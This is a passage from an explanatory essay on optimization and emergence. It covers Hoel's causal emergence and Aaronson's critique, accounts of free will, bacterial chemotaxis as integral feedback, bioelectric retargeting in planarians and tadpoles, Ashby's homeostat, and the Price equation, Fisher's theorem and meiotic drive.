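If we group states 1, 2 and 3 into a macrostate A and call state 4 B, then A always leads to A and B always leads to B. If we set A and B equally often, the next macrostate has 1 bit of entropy, and no uncertainty remains once we know which we set, so the effective information is 1 bit. The coarser description has more effective information because it leaves out the random movement within A. Similarly, an incoming signal may reliably make a neuron fire even though noise makes the exact movement of its ions unpredictable.

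The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that the comparison isn't fair. Setting A and B equally often means choosing state 4 half the time, whereas the first calculation chose it only a quarter of the time. If we keep the original choices, A comes up three-quarters of the time and B one-quarter. The entropy of that distribution is

(3/4 × log₂ 4/3) + (1/4 × log₂ 4) ≈ 0.81 bits,

so the higher level's advantage disappears.

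In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, Aaronson works through a similar example with eight states. Seven of them lead to state 1, and the eighth stays where it is. This gives about 0.54 bits before grouping the seven and 1 bit afterwards, and again the gain depends on changing how often we choose each state. More generally, someone who knows the microstate can work out the macrostate, so knowing the microstate must be at least as good for predicting what comes next. Hoel wrote a response, and Aaronson stood by his objection.

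Aaronson does not deny that higher-level causes exist, and he is happy to say that he scratched his nose because it itched. But he thinks such facts pose no problem for the view that particles and their laws determine what his nose does.

### Causal Emergence 2.0

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) presents a later version of the theory, in which the new score is determinism plus specificity minus 1. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. Determinism is high when each state has a predictable successor, and specificity is high when different states have different successors. The new score equals the effective information divided by log₂ n, where n is the number of states.

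The new version also gives credit to several levels instead of picking one winner. We can group the four-state system in two steps, first combining states 1 and 2 and then adding state 3:

| Description | Score | Credit for this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| {1, 2}, 3, 4 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| {1, 2, 3}, 4 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

Hoel still recommends setting the states at each level equally often. Someone who tests whether a switch controls a light will try "on" and "off" without weighting them by the number of atoms involved. This is reasonable when we want to know what we could do with the switch. But Hoel says the theory no longer depends on this choice, because the score can rise even when the higher-level inputs come from grouping the lower-level ones.

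That is true of the four-state system. With Aaronson's matched inputs, the score rises from 0.41 to 0.81. The information is about 0.81 bits at both levels, so the score doubles only because we divide by log₂ 4 = 2 before the grouping and by log₂ 2 = 1 after it. In one of Hoel's examples, eight states form two groups of four, and the system moves at random within whichever group it starts in. Knowing the current state gives exactly 1 bit about the next one at both levels, but the score rises from one-third to 1.

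So the new score measures how efficiently a description uses the states it distinguishes. It addresses the complaint that the result depended on a special choice of inputs, but it doesn't weaken Aaronson's point that the higher level adds no predictive power.

Hoel makes a better argument elsewhere in the theory, that a cause should be both sufficient and necessary for its effect. Being in state 1 is sufficient for the system to end up in A, but not necessary, since states 2 and 3 also lead to A. Being in A is both sufficient and necessary. Similarly, a thermostat reading of 20° requires the room to be at 20°, but doesn't require the exact arrangement of its air molecules. This is Yablo's point about the pigeon, stated in terms of probability. Aaronson need not reject it, because a cause of the right size need not be the best basis for prediction.

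In a closed system with finitely many states and a deterministic, reversible law, each state has exactly one successor and no two states share a successor. The lowest level therefore scores 1, and no grouping can improve on it. Hoel accepts that causal emergence then vanishes. He replies that only a model of the whole universe would be closed in this way, and that such a model would contain no causes because nobody could intervene on it from outside. Like steering, causal emergence in Hoel's sense shows up in parts of the world and in incomplete descriptions of it.

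### What "could have" means

Deciding between options seems to require more than an intention that affects what happens. A commuter who takes the bridge to work presumably could have taken the ferry. But if physical laws are deterministic, the state of the world a thousand years ago already settled which way she would go.

In essays on free will from 2008, Yudkowsky treats "could" as a label that a search procedure puts on the options it can reach. A program for choosing a route might label a bridge and a ferry as reachable, but not a closed tunnel. It compares the travel times and picks the bridge, which takes 20 minutes, over the ferry, which takes 35. Anyone who knew the program and the times could have predicted this, but the label still marks a real difference between the ferry and the tunnel. The program would have chosen the ferry if it had been faster, but no change in the travel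 times would have led it to choose the tunnel. The search also depends on the label, because the program has to evaluate options it will reject in order to find the best one.

On this account, the commuter's comparison of the two routes is part of how the particles settle that she takes the bridge, so determinism doesn't bypass her deliberation.

Christian List argues that the alternatives come from the relation between levels. A description of the commuter as an agent might include only that she wants to be at work by nine and has not yet decided how to get there. Many physical states fit this description. From some of them the laws lead to her taking the bridge, and from others the ferry. The agent-level state therefore has two possible futures, even though each physical state has only one. This is a case of Butterfield's levels failing to mesh. List regards both futures as genuine possibilities,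 not just gaps in our knowledge, because acting otherwise is an agent-level idea with no counterpart in physics.

Open futures of this kind are not enough for free will, since a tossed coin also has them if we describe it coarsely. List therefore also requires that the person is an agent with intentions and that those intentions control what she does.

Yudkowsky and List agree that "she could have taken the ferry" can be true in a deterministic world, and that we should not look for its meaning at the level of particles. They disagree about what would make it false. Suppose psychologists found a complete set of laws for the commuter's thoughts, under which her beliefs and desires always led to exactly one choice. On List's account, the statement would then be false, because only one choice would be possible at that level. It would still be true on Yudkowsky's account, because her search would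 still mark both routes as reachable. The route program is already in this position, since its own rules allow only one choice.

Incompatibilists, who think that free will is incompatible with determinism, find neither account sufficient. In his consequence argument, Peter van Inwagen reasons that if determinism is true, our actions follow from the laws of nature and the distant past, and that since neither of those is up to us, our actions aren't either. An incompatibilist can object to Yudkowsky that being able to do something if one chose to is not enough for free will. Someone with a severe phobia might pick up a spider if she chose to, but be unable to make that choice. The incompatibilist can reply to List that the commuter was actually in one of the physical states that lead to the bridge and had no way to be in a different one.

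The phobia example shows that the label needs a further condition, perhaps that the person's choice would respond to good reasons. The commuter meets it, because she would have taken the ferry if someone had told her that the bridge was closed. The consequence argument is harder to settle. It assumes that we lack control over everything that follows from things we don't control, which its defenders find obvious and its critics deny. This dispute is about what kind of freedom we have, and perhaps about whether we deserve praise or blame, but it doesn't affect whether choices make a difference. If the commuter had chosen the ferry, she would have crossed the river by ferry, whether or not she was free to choose it in van Inwagen's sense.

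### A second set of laws?

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) go further in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, claiming that an agent can follow its own laws at a coarse level, independent of the laws that govern its parts, without violating physics.

They start with a result that resembles Kim's argument. Let x be the state of the base, such as the activity of neurons, and let X = b(x) be a higher-level property that x determines. Suppose that the next state of the base depends on both:

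next x = p(x, X).

We can replace X with b(x), and the right-hand side then depends on x alone (the full equation in Ohmura and colleagues' paper also includes outside inputs). They conclude that X is an epiphenomenon, meaning that it has no causal power.

Ohmura and colleagues avoid this problem by adding something that x does not determine. The higher level now contains several functions and a sequence of symbols that combines them into an equation. The base keeps adjusting itself until the equation holds, much as a thermostat reduces the gap between the actual and desired temperature. The sequence changes according to a separate law, P, which they identify with the "I" that starts an action.

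For example, suppose X multiplies a number by x and Y adds y. The current sequence requires that XY = YX, meaning that the order doesn't matter. With x = 3, y = 2 and an input of 5, adding first gives 3 × (5 + 2) = 21 and multiplying first gives 3 × 5 + 2 = 17, so the error is 4. The base reduces the error by lowering x to 1, where both orders give 7. P then changes the sequence to require that X = Y. With x = 1 and y = 2, X turns 5 into 5 and Y turns it into 7, so there is a new error and the base starts to move again. P set the new requirement, and nothing in x or y determined it.

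The sequence is independent only of the part of the system that Ohmura and colleagues chose to call the base. If the model runs on a computer, some memory cells hold x and y and others hold the sequence, and all of them obey the same physics. If we enlarge the base to include every cell, a single law takes the whole memory from one state to the next. The sequence then depends on the base just as X did, so by their own argument it has no causal power. A nonphysical sequence could escape this result, but then something outside physics would be moving the base, and they explicitly want to keep physics causally closed.

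Their opening result also proves less than they think, because being able to leave a property out of an equation doesn't show that the property causes nothing. Suppose a heater switches on when the average of three sensors falls below 20°. We can write its rule without the word "average", by adding the three readings and checking whether the total is below 60. But readings of 17°, 19° and 21° switch the heater on just as 18°, 19° and 20° do, and in both cases the low average makes the difference.

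Ohmura and colleagues reject tests of this sort for causes that supervene on the base, because nobody can change the average without changing at least one reading. This is a real problem for the claim that the average acts on the readings that make it up, but much less of one for the claim that the average makes a difference to the heater, which is separate from the readings and responds later.

The model does describe a useful arrangement in which one part of a system sets targets and another pursues them. The builders' chamber would have the same arrangement if one builder kept redrawing the blueprint while the others followed it, and this would not require a second set of laws.

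## How does a living body reach a target that none of its molecules has?

The builders in Flint's chamber can check their work against a blueprint. A bacterium and a flatworm both return to a particular state after a disturbance, even though the bacterium has no blueprint of how it should swim and no cell in the flatworm has a picture of a flatworm. Biologists can explain the bacterium's return almost molecule by molecule. They know much less about what determines the end state in animals that rebuild or reshape parts of their bodies, though they have found ways to change it.

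### A bacterium that gets used to its surroundings

*Escherichia coli* swims in nearly straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that leave it facing in a random direction. Active receptors on its surface make it tumble more often. An attractant such as the amino acid aspartate makes the receptors less active, so a cell that meets more of it tumbles less and keeps going. But if the concentration then stays at the new level, the cell gradually returns to its usual tumbling rate, a process biologists call adaptation. Without adaptation, a cell where attractant is plentiful would have few active receptors left and could hardly respond to a further increase.

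Two enzymes bring the return about. CheR attaches small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, which makes them more active. CheB removes the tags. In *Robustness in simple biochemical networks* (1997), Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed that CheR works at a constant rate whatever the receptors are doing, while CheB removes tags only from active receptors. If m is the number of tags and a is the number of active receptors, a simplified version of their model is

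dm/dt = r − ba,

where r is the rate at which CheR adds tags and b is the rate at which CheB removes them for each active receptor. The number of tags stops changing only when a = r/b. This value, a*, is the set point. The attractant concentration does not appear in it, and neither does the total number of receptors or the effect that each tag has on them. No molecule stores the set point either, because it is just the activity at which two rates balance.

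The same equation can be written as

m(t) = m(0) + b ∫ (a* − a) dt.

The tags add up all past differences between the set point and the actual activity, so engineers call this integral feedback. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* reports that Yi and colleagues showed that adaptation in bacteria has this form.

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that r is 0.1 and b is 0.3 per minute, so a* is 0.33, and that a = m − s, where s is the effect of the attractant. If s suddenly rises by 0.2, the activity drops to 0.13. Tags then build up, at first by 0.06 per minute and later more slowly. After ten minutes the activity is 0.01 below the set point, and the gap keeps shrinking as the increase in m approaches 0.2. If the number of extra tags were instead always proportional to the current shortfall, say four times as large, the activity would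 never fully recover. A shortfall of 0.04 would remain, because without a shortfall there would be no extra tags.

Barkai and Leibler randomly changed the parameters of their model and found that most of the resulting model cells still adapted almost exactly. Uri Alon, Michael Surette, Barkai and Leibler tested this on living cells in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis* (1999). They engineered bacteria to make different amounts of the proteins involved, including up to about fifty times the normal amount of CheR. For each amount, they added a large dose of attractant and compared the tumbling rate after adaptation with the rate beforehand. The two rates were nearly equal at every amount, although the tumbling rate and the time the cells took to adapt varied greatly from one amount to another.

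This is what the equation predicts. Doubling r doubles the set point, but the cell returns to the new set point as exactly as it did to the old one. So the set point depends on the two enzymes, and changing the amount of one is a simple way to retarget the cell. Proteins further along, between the receptors and the motors, affect how much the cell tumbles at a given receptor activity, but not whether the activity recovers. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* also traces the robustness to the adding and removing of tags rather than to the rest of the pathway.

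The target set here contains every state in which the activity is close to a*, whatever the attractant concentration and the number of tags. The basin covers all the concentrations that the cell can compensate for, and it is limited because each receptor has only a few places for tags. The disturbances are changes in concentration and in the amounts of most of the cell's proteins.

The tags serve the same function as the two-bit controller's memory. After the attractant rises, the activity returns to its original level, but the tags have increased by 0.2, so the difference between the old and new surroundings is now stored in the tags.

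Exact adaptation also requires that the rates of adding and removing tags don't depend directly on how many tags there already are. *Transient dynamic phenotypes as criteria for model discrimination* uses the same condition to prove that a model of another bacterium, *Rhodobacter sphaeroides*, adapts. If some tags also fall off by themselves, at a rate of 0.05m, the resting activity is 0.14 when s is 1 and 0.11 when s is 1.2, so the cell no longer returns to its earlier activity. Real cells probably fall short of exact adaptation in ways like this. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare, and that coming close may be good enough for a living cell.

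### Finding food by missing the set point

The cell drifts toward food because its activity stays away from the set point while it moves. Returning to the set point doesn't by itself bring it closer. If s rises at a steady rate v because the cell is swimming toward the source, the tags can keep up only if r − ba = v, so the activity stays at a* − v/b. With v = 0.03, that is 0.23 instead of 0.33. The cell therefore tumbles less while conditions improve and more while they get worse.

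In *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) stress the difference between a cell in constant surroundings and one that is navigating. Where a cell swims affects what it senses next, which can keep its sensors away from their resting state. Integral feedback guarantees only that the activity recovers if the input stays constant, so it does not by itself explain how well a cell navigates.

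Adaptation also lets the cell navigate at very different concentrations. The receptors become less sensitive as the background concentration rises, and *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology* describes the result as a response to proportional changes. A rise from 10 to 20 units has about the same effect as a rise from 100 to 200.

So the bacterium is an optimizing system in two ways. Inside the cell, receptor activity tends toward a small target set, and the cell as a whole tends to move from many starting places toward regions with more attractant. The equation for the tags describes only the inner target. To describe the outer one, we also have to include the swimming, the tumbling and how the attractant is spread through the water.

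### Worms that stay two-headed

Planarians are small flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. When a *Dugesia japonica* loses its head and tail, the trunk normally regrows a head at the front and a tail at the back. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017) put such trunks in octanol for the first days after the cut. Octanol blocks gap junctions, the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange charged particles and small molecules. Three weeks later, about 25% of several hundred worms had a head at each end and 72% looked normal. The few others had no eyes.

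The team then removed both heads from 100 of the two-headed worms and let the trunks regrow in plain water. All 100 grew two heads again, although the octanol was long gone. Repeated cuts over several months gave the same result. The treatment had also affected some worms that looked normal. When the team cut 155 normal-looking worms in plain water, 23%, or about 36, grew two heads. The rest looked normal again, and further cuts produced two-headed worms in roughly the same proportion. If a quarter of the remaining one-headed worms change at every cut, only about 24% will still have one head after five rounds.

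*Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that octanol causes this lasting change without altering the worm's genetic sequences. Another drug, SCH-28080, can undo the change. Cells keep a voltage across their outer membranes, and SCH-28080 makes this voltage more negative by blocking an ion pump. When Durant and colleagues cut 102 two-headed worms and treated them with this drug, 34% grew back with one head, and they continued to do so through at least four more rounds of cutting without the drug. All the untreated two-headed worms remained two-headed.

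The team looked for what the normal-looking worms carried from one cut to the next. The head and tail genes they tested were active in the usual places, and the dividing stem cells were distributed as usual. But a voltage-sensitive dye showed that in treated worms that later grew a second head, cells near the tail had a less negative voltage than in normal worms, much like cells near the head. The dye reached only the outermost cell layers. The team also mainly compared normal worms with those that went on to grow two heads, so the comparison doesn't show whether voltage would have predicted which worms would change. The effect of SCH-28080 is better evidence that voltage is a cause, although the drug works on only a third of the animals, which leaves much unexplained.

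Planarians sometimes grow two heads without any treatment, but this seems too rare to explain 36 two-headed worms among 155. *Space travel has effects on planarian regeneration*, a reply to critics of another experiment, cites the laboratory's observations of many thousands of *D. japonica* over 17 years as evidence of that rarity. Even a natural rate of one in a hundred would produce only one or two such worms among 155. Oviedo and colleagues had already found that two-headed worms stay two-headed, and silencing three of the worm's gap-junction genes has the same initial effect as octanol. *The Flatworm Macrostomum lignano Is a Powerful Model Organism* describes experiments from the 1940s and 1950s in which Marsh and Beams used electricity to control the head-to-tail axis of fragments. The finding about normal-looking worms is newer and, although it rests on repeated batches of animals,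 it comes from a single laboratory's study.

### Has the worm's target changed?

After treatment with octanol, a trunk that used to grow one head grows two, so the worm's effective rule has changed at the level of anatomy. The rule need not have changed at the level of cells. The worm's voltages, chemical signals and tissues are all part of its state, and the treatment could have moved this state from one basin of attraction into another, as a hard enough push can send a ball over a ridge into the next valley. Both descriptions are correct and consistent with fixed genes and physical laws.

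Visible anatomy isn't enough to predict what a cut will produce in the normal-looking worms. Two worms with the same visible anatomy can regenerate differently because one has had octanol. In Butterfield's terms, the levels don't mesh, and we would need finer macrostates, perhaps including voltage, to make the prediction.

A planarian is evidently easier to retarget than Flint's tree, because nobody had to edit its genes. Octanol contains no instructions for building a head, and *Bioelectric networks* compares such interventions to a simple trigger that starts a complicated behaviour, while the tissue itself supplies the details. The choice of targets also seems limited. According to *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, altering bioelectric signals has produced planarians with two heads or none, and has changed their shape and size, but how permanent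 these changes are depends on the species. Nobody has shown that an arbitrary body can be specified this way, as the square-root program can be given a different number.

### Tadpole faces

Experiments on tadpoles have tested whether a body can correct a misshapen part, rather than replace a missing one. Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012), in *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole*, found that *Xenopus laevis* tadpoles with abnormal jaws and gill arches gradually corrected many of these defects as they grew.

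In *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles*, Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues (2019) compared four ways of deforming tadpoles' faces. Three were drugs or chemicals given to embryos, and the fourth was an injected molecule that interferes with cartilage formation. They measured the tadpoles at an early stage and again several stages later, before they became frogs.

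| Treatment | Measure | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thioridazine | Severely malformed cartilage | Over 60% | 13% |
| Ethanol | Severely malformed cartilage | 24% | 12% |
| Injected molecule | Any malformed cartilage | About 80% | 43% |
| ICI 118,551 | Severely malformed or missing cartilage | 90–98% | 90–98% |

In the thioridazine group, the nostrils also moved. Their angle to the middle of the face was off by more than 10° on average at the early stage and by less than 3° later. The mouth's position became statistically indistinguishable from normal. Individual tadpoles varied, and a tadpole with two misshapen eyes could correct one eye much better than the other. Pinet and colleagues also mention an unrelated study in which untreated tadpoles' facial cartilage became less variable as they developed. This is good evidence of a target set, because the spread of shapes narrowed even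 though nobody had caused a defect.

The failures show the limits of the basin. Pinet and colleagues inferred from the ICI 118,551 group that these tadpoles can reshape cartilage but cannot replace missing cartilage. Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, found another limit. Tadpoles again corrected most of the damage from thioridazine, but defects from ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, stayed or became worse. The ivermectin tadpoles' mouths narrowed further, and their eyes looked normal at first but were misshapen later, so these faces were moving away from the usual shape.

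There are at least two possible explanations. Ivermectin may have damaged something the correction depends on, such as the facial nerves, which looked different in the two groups. Or it may have changed the target. Ivermectin opens chloride channels and can therefore alter cell voltages, and *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* describes a pattern of voltages in the embryo that helps determine where the parts of the face will form. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. To do that, one would need to disturb a tadpole that has an ivermectin face and see whether it returns to that face.

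The three tadpole studies come from two laboratories at Tufts University, where Durant and colleagues also worked. More than one experiment supports the correction of thioridazine defects, but these experiments are not fully independent.

### Does it help to speak of goals?

Physiologists have long been wary of saying that bodies have goals, since this can sound as if the future were causing the present. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), one of the founding papers of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed a definition of purpose that avoids this problem. Behaviour is purposeful in their sense if the difference between the current state and the goal controls it through negative feedback, as in a torpedo that follows its target. That difference exists in the present, so nothing has to act backwards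 in time.

Michael Levin, whose laboratory did the planarian experiments, and his colleagues treat bioelectric patterns as stored set points for anatomy. They argue that we can often predict and control a body better by asking what it is trying to build than by following its molecules. *On Having No Head* develops a parallel with the brain, in which genes provide the hardware but the cells' activity provides the content. Experiments have confirmed predictions from this parallel, for example that ion channels, gap junctions and neurotransmitters play a part in development.

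Critics reply that once we have described the feedback, a goal explains nothing more. *E. coli* is their best case. We can use the equation for the tags to predict where the activity will settle, how fast it will get there and when it will fail to. Saying "the cell is trying to keep its activity at a*" adds no prediction, and it could mislead people into looking for a place where the cell stores a*, though no such place exists.

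The critics' position is weaker for the planarian, because nobody has an equation like that for a head. *A functional genomics screen in planarians reveals regulators of whole-brain regeneration* summarizes part of what biologists know. Signals called Wnts mark the tail end, and other proteins, including Notum, block them at the head end so that a head and brain can grow. But the paper says the mechanisms specific to regrowing a brain remain mysterious. Until someone works them out, "this worm will grow two heads if we cut it" may well be the most useful description available.

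These predictions may have come from knowledge of the mechanism rather than from the idea of a goal. Durant and colleagues distinguished between a worm's current anatomy and the anatomy it would regrow, which makes sense of their normal-looking worms. But this distinction can also be described as a switch with two stable positions, and they chose SCH-28080 because of what they knew about voltage. Levin's laboratory also builds mechanistic models. The one in *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria* has nerves carrying chemical signals along the body, and it predicts what share of fragments will grow two heads. The description "tadpoles try to make a normal face" fits the thioridazine results but gives the wrong answer for ivermectin. Goal descriptions summarize well what happens inside the basin, but to find its edge we usually have to study the mechanism or run the experiment.

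Some claims about what a body is for do yield numbers that no one has put in beforehand. Bialek (2026), in *Optimization principles, revisited*, gives the example of an insect's eye, which consists of many small lenses on a roughly spherical head of radius R. Narrower lenses give more pixels, with an angular size of about d/R for lenses of width d. But light of wavelength λ spreads out as it passes through a lens, which blurs the image by an angle of about λ/d. The sharpest image comes when the two are about equal:

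d ≈ √(λR).

For green light and a head one millimetre in radius, this lens width is a little over 20 micrometres. Horace Barlow measured insects of many sizes in a museum and found that lens width does grow with the square root of head size. Bialek takes such a claim seriously only if someone can define the quantity, calculate the limit on it and measure how close the animal comes. The claim that "the worm is trying to be a normal worm" doesn't yet meet this standard. It would come much closer with a measure of how far a body is from its target shape and a prediction of how that distance shrinks after different injuries.

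A goal description has a clear advantage for one kind of system. In the 1940s the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine of four electrical units that each moved a needle and affected the other three. If a needle moved too far from the middle, a switch changed that unit's connections to a new random setting. This continued until the machine reached a combination of settings that kept all four needles near the middle. Each unit had 25 settings, so there were 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations.

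When Ashby reversed a connection by hand, the needles would swing away, and the machine would eventually switch to other settings that brought them back. Predictions based only on the current wiring would have been wrong as soon as a switch moved, but the prediction that the needles would end up near the middle remained good throughout. A complete description of the mechanism would include the switches, but someone could have predicted where the needles would end up without knowing most of that description, including which of the 390,625 combinations the machine was using.

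## What does natural selection optimize, and at which level?

In natural selection, the variants of an organism that leave more offspring in the conditions they live in become more common, because offspring resemble their parents. No part of this process stores a description of an eye or a wing, or compares existing animals with a better one. It has no counterpart to the blueprint in Flint's chamber or the switches in Ashby's homeostat. A farmer who breeds cows for milk does have a target, and can pursue it even if each step makes the cows less healthy. In the wild, a variant gets no advantage now from being useful a hundred generations later.

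Natural selection has produced eyes and wings, which score very high on Yudkowsky's measure. Biologists disagree about whether selection reliably increases any quantity and, if it does, whether that quantity belongs to genes, organisms or groups.

### The Price equation

In the early 1970s George Price found an equation that splits the change in a population's average into two parts. Let zᵢ be a trait of parent i, such as its length, and wᵢ its number of offspring divided by the average number per parent. Let Δzᵢ be the difference between its offspring's average trait and its own. Then the average trait z̄ changes by

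Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

The first term, the covariance between success and the trait, is the part due to selection. It is positive if parents with a higher z tend to have more offspring. The second term, the part due to transmission, is the average difference in z between offspring and their parents, with each parent weighted by its number of offspring.

For example, some whiptail lizards reproduce without mating. Suppose three of them have tails of 10, 11 and 12 cm and leave one, two and three daughters, and each daughter's tail is 0.1 cm shorter than her mother's. The selection term is 0.33 cm and the transmission term is −0.1 cm, so the average tail length rises from 11 to 11.23 cm.

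The Price equation follows from algebra alone, so it holds whatever the numbers are and can't show by itself that selection optimizes anything. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) derives it from the rule for the change in a product. Economists use the same rule to split a wage gap between two groups into a part due to different levels of education and a part due to different pay for the same education. Gardner (2015) points out in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* that anyone who uses the Price equation first has to choose what is reproducing, which population to compare it within, which trait to follow and how to measure success.

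### What Fisher's theorem does and doesn't imply

The trait can be fitness itself, meaning an organism's expected number of offspring. In 1930 the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published a result about fitness that he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Selection does not always raise a population's average fitness, though many people have taken the theorem to mean that it does.

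Fisher predicted each individual's fitness from the gene variants, or alleles, that it carries. If allele i has frequency pᵢ and adds bᵢ to fitness on average, the average fitness w̄ is the sum of the products bᵢpᵢ (with the constant in the prediction treated as one more effect, whose frequency is always 1). If pᵢ′ is the new frequency, average fitness changes by

Δw̄ = Σ bᵢΔpᵢ + Σ pᵢ′Δbᵢ.

The theorem concerns only the first sum, in which the frequencies change but the effects stay fixed. If we measure fitness in units of its current average, then by the Price equation Δpᵢ is the covariance between carrying allele i and fitness. The first sum is then the covariance between predicted and actual fitness. Least-squares errors are uncorrelated with the predictions, so this covariance equals the variance of predicted fitness, which biologists call the additive genetic variance. A variance is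 never negative, so this part of the change never lowers average fitness.

The second sum can lower it. Suppose half the plants in a field have an allele for wide roots, which take water from their neighbours, and each plant's offspring inherit its type. Wide-rooted plants leave 1.2 offspring each and the others 0.8, so the average is 1 and the wide-rooted share rises from 50% to 60%. The allele adds 0.4 offspring, so Fisher's part of the change is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, which is also the variance in fitness, 0.2². But suppose the extra competition costs every plant 0.1 offspring. The two types now leave 1.1 and 0.7, and the average is

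0.6 × 1.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.94.

The first sum contributed +0.04 and the second −0.10. Fisher called changes like the second "deterioration of the environment". Frank recounts that in 1941 Fisher insisted he had never written about the evolution of average fitness, and wondered why the geneticist Sewall Wright kept linking the theorem to it. According to *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, the popular version of the theorem holds only under very restrictive conditions.

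Fisher does not count the loss as an effect of selection, even though selection filled the field with wide roots. Frank defends this by arguing that mating and recombination reshuffle combinations of genes without changing gene frequencies, so a change in frequency is what selection directly passes on. Physicists similarly treat gravity as a separate force even though a body's path also depends on friction. Price and the mathematical biologist Warren Ewens, who both worked out what Fisher had meant, disputed his definitions and his causal interpretation. *A simple completion of Fisher’s fundamental theorem of natural selection* treats the theorem as essentially a proposal of two definitions, one of fitness and one of "due to natural selection", with a powerful result for anyone who adopts both, which seems a fair reading. At each moment, selection shifts a population toward whatever does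 better under present conditions, and this can leave all its members worse off.

### Two groups with altruists

In biology, an altruist is an organism that helps others reproduce and reproduces less itself as a result. Suppose there are two groups, and the one with more altruists grows faster.

| | Altruists before | Altruists after |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 80 of 100 (80%) | 117 of 150 (78%) |
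| Second group | 20 of 100 (20%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |
| Both together | 100 of 200 (50%) | 135 of 250 (54%) |

Altruists become a smaller share of each group, because helping reduces their own reproduction while the others benefit without helping. But the altruists' share of the whole population rises, because the group with more of them has grown by half.

We can also get this result from the Price equation by treating the two groups as the parents. Their sizes afterwards, divided by the average of 125, are 1.2 and 0.8. The covariance between these relative sizes and the groups' original shares of altruists is 0.06, and the average change within the groups is −0.02. The sum is 0.04, or four percentage points. Gardner calls the covariance group selection and the average change within-group selection.

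In Simpson's paradox, a trend reverses when we combine groups. In a famous case, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than men to graduate school overall, but not when researchers looked at each department separately. Women tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson compared the spread of altruism to this case, but Gardner thinks the analogy is poor. The women presumably didn't cause those low rates, whereas altruists cause their group to grow.

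The rise in altruism need not last. If the groups stayed separate and the same trends continued, with the first group growing by half each generation and the share of altruists falling by two percentage points in both, the overall share of altruists would peak at about 63% after six generations. It would then decline, because nearly everyone would live in the first group, where the share of altruists is falling. For altruism to last, the groups would have to keep breaking up and re-forming with different shares of altruists, or something would have to reduce the competition within them.

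Gardner similarly concludes that groups should look designed for their own success only when there is no selection within them, because a version of Fisher's theorem holds for groups only under that condition. Groups of clones come close to meeting this condition. A body's cells are nearly clones, and although a tumour's cells outgrow their neighbours, their line normally ends when the body dies, so Gardner doesn't count their spread as selection in the strict sense. One exception is the facial cancer that Tasmanian devils transmit by biting. It can outlive its hosts, and Gardner regards it as a separate, parasitic individual.

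How to measure a group's success is also unclear. In an example from the philosopher Samir Okasha, one group produces twelve offspring that form four groups of three, and another produces twelve that form three groups of four. The two tie if we count individual offspring, but the first does better if we count offspring groups. Gardner would instead weight the offspring by their expected genetic contribution to distant generations, which gives the same answer whether we add up individuals or groups.

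### A gene that spreads at its carriers' expense

A gene can also become more common without helping the organism that carries it. Mice usually pass each of their two copies of a chromosome to half their offspring. The *t* haplotype, a block of linked genes covering about a third of mouse chromosome 17, breaks this rule. In males with one copy, it impairs the swimming of sperm that lack it. Manser, Lindholm and colleagues (2011) report in *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* that these males pass it to up to 90% of their offspring. In crosses reported in *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, fathers passed it to 90% of their offspring and mothers to 52%, close to the usual half. Biologists call this biased inheritance meiotic drive, and they call the genes that cause it driving genes.

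Males carrying the *t* haplotype pass it to about 90% of their offspring, and females pass it to 50%. The average is about 70% instead of the usual 50%, so while the haplotype is rare, it becomes about 1.4 times as common each generation. For most variants, embryos with two copies die. When two carriers of such a variant mate, 45% of their embryos die, compared with 25% if both parents passed it on half the time.

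A standard model that includes only the drive and these deaths predicts that they balance when a third of all copies of the chromosome are *t* haplotypes, which means two-thirds of adults carry one. In each generation, the drive then raises the share from 33% to 47%, and the deaths of one in five embryos bring it back to 33%. The model returns to this balance from any starting share except zero. So the model population is an optimizing system by Flint's definition, even though every population in its target set loses a fifth of its embryos.

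In the Price equation, whether the drive counts as selection depends on whether we follow sperm or mice. If we follow sperm, the drive is selection, because sperm with the *t* haplotype fertilize more eggs than sperm without it. If we follow mice, it is part of the transmission term, because fathers with one copy of the *t* haplotype pass it to more than half of their offspring. In the model, the only selection among mice is the death of embryos with two copies.

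The *t* haplotype's share in the wild is usually between 5% and 15%. Manser and colleagues sampled 2,177 pups from a population living in a barn near Zurich, where the share fell from about 24% to 4.5% over five and a half years. They suspect it fell because many females were mating with more than one male. Male carriers produce fewer working sperm, and *Meiotic drive changes sperm precedence patterns in house mice* reports that they father very few pups when they compete with other males. Simulations with frequent multiple mating fit the decline much better than the standard model did, but the team's estimate of the carriers' disadvantage came from only four litters. Female carriers in the barn also lived longer than other females, so average fitness there would have been highest with a few *t* haplotypes present.

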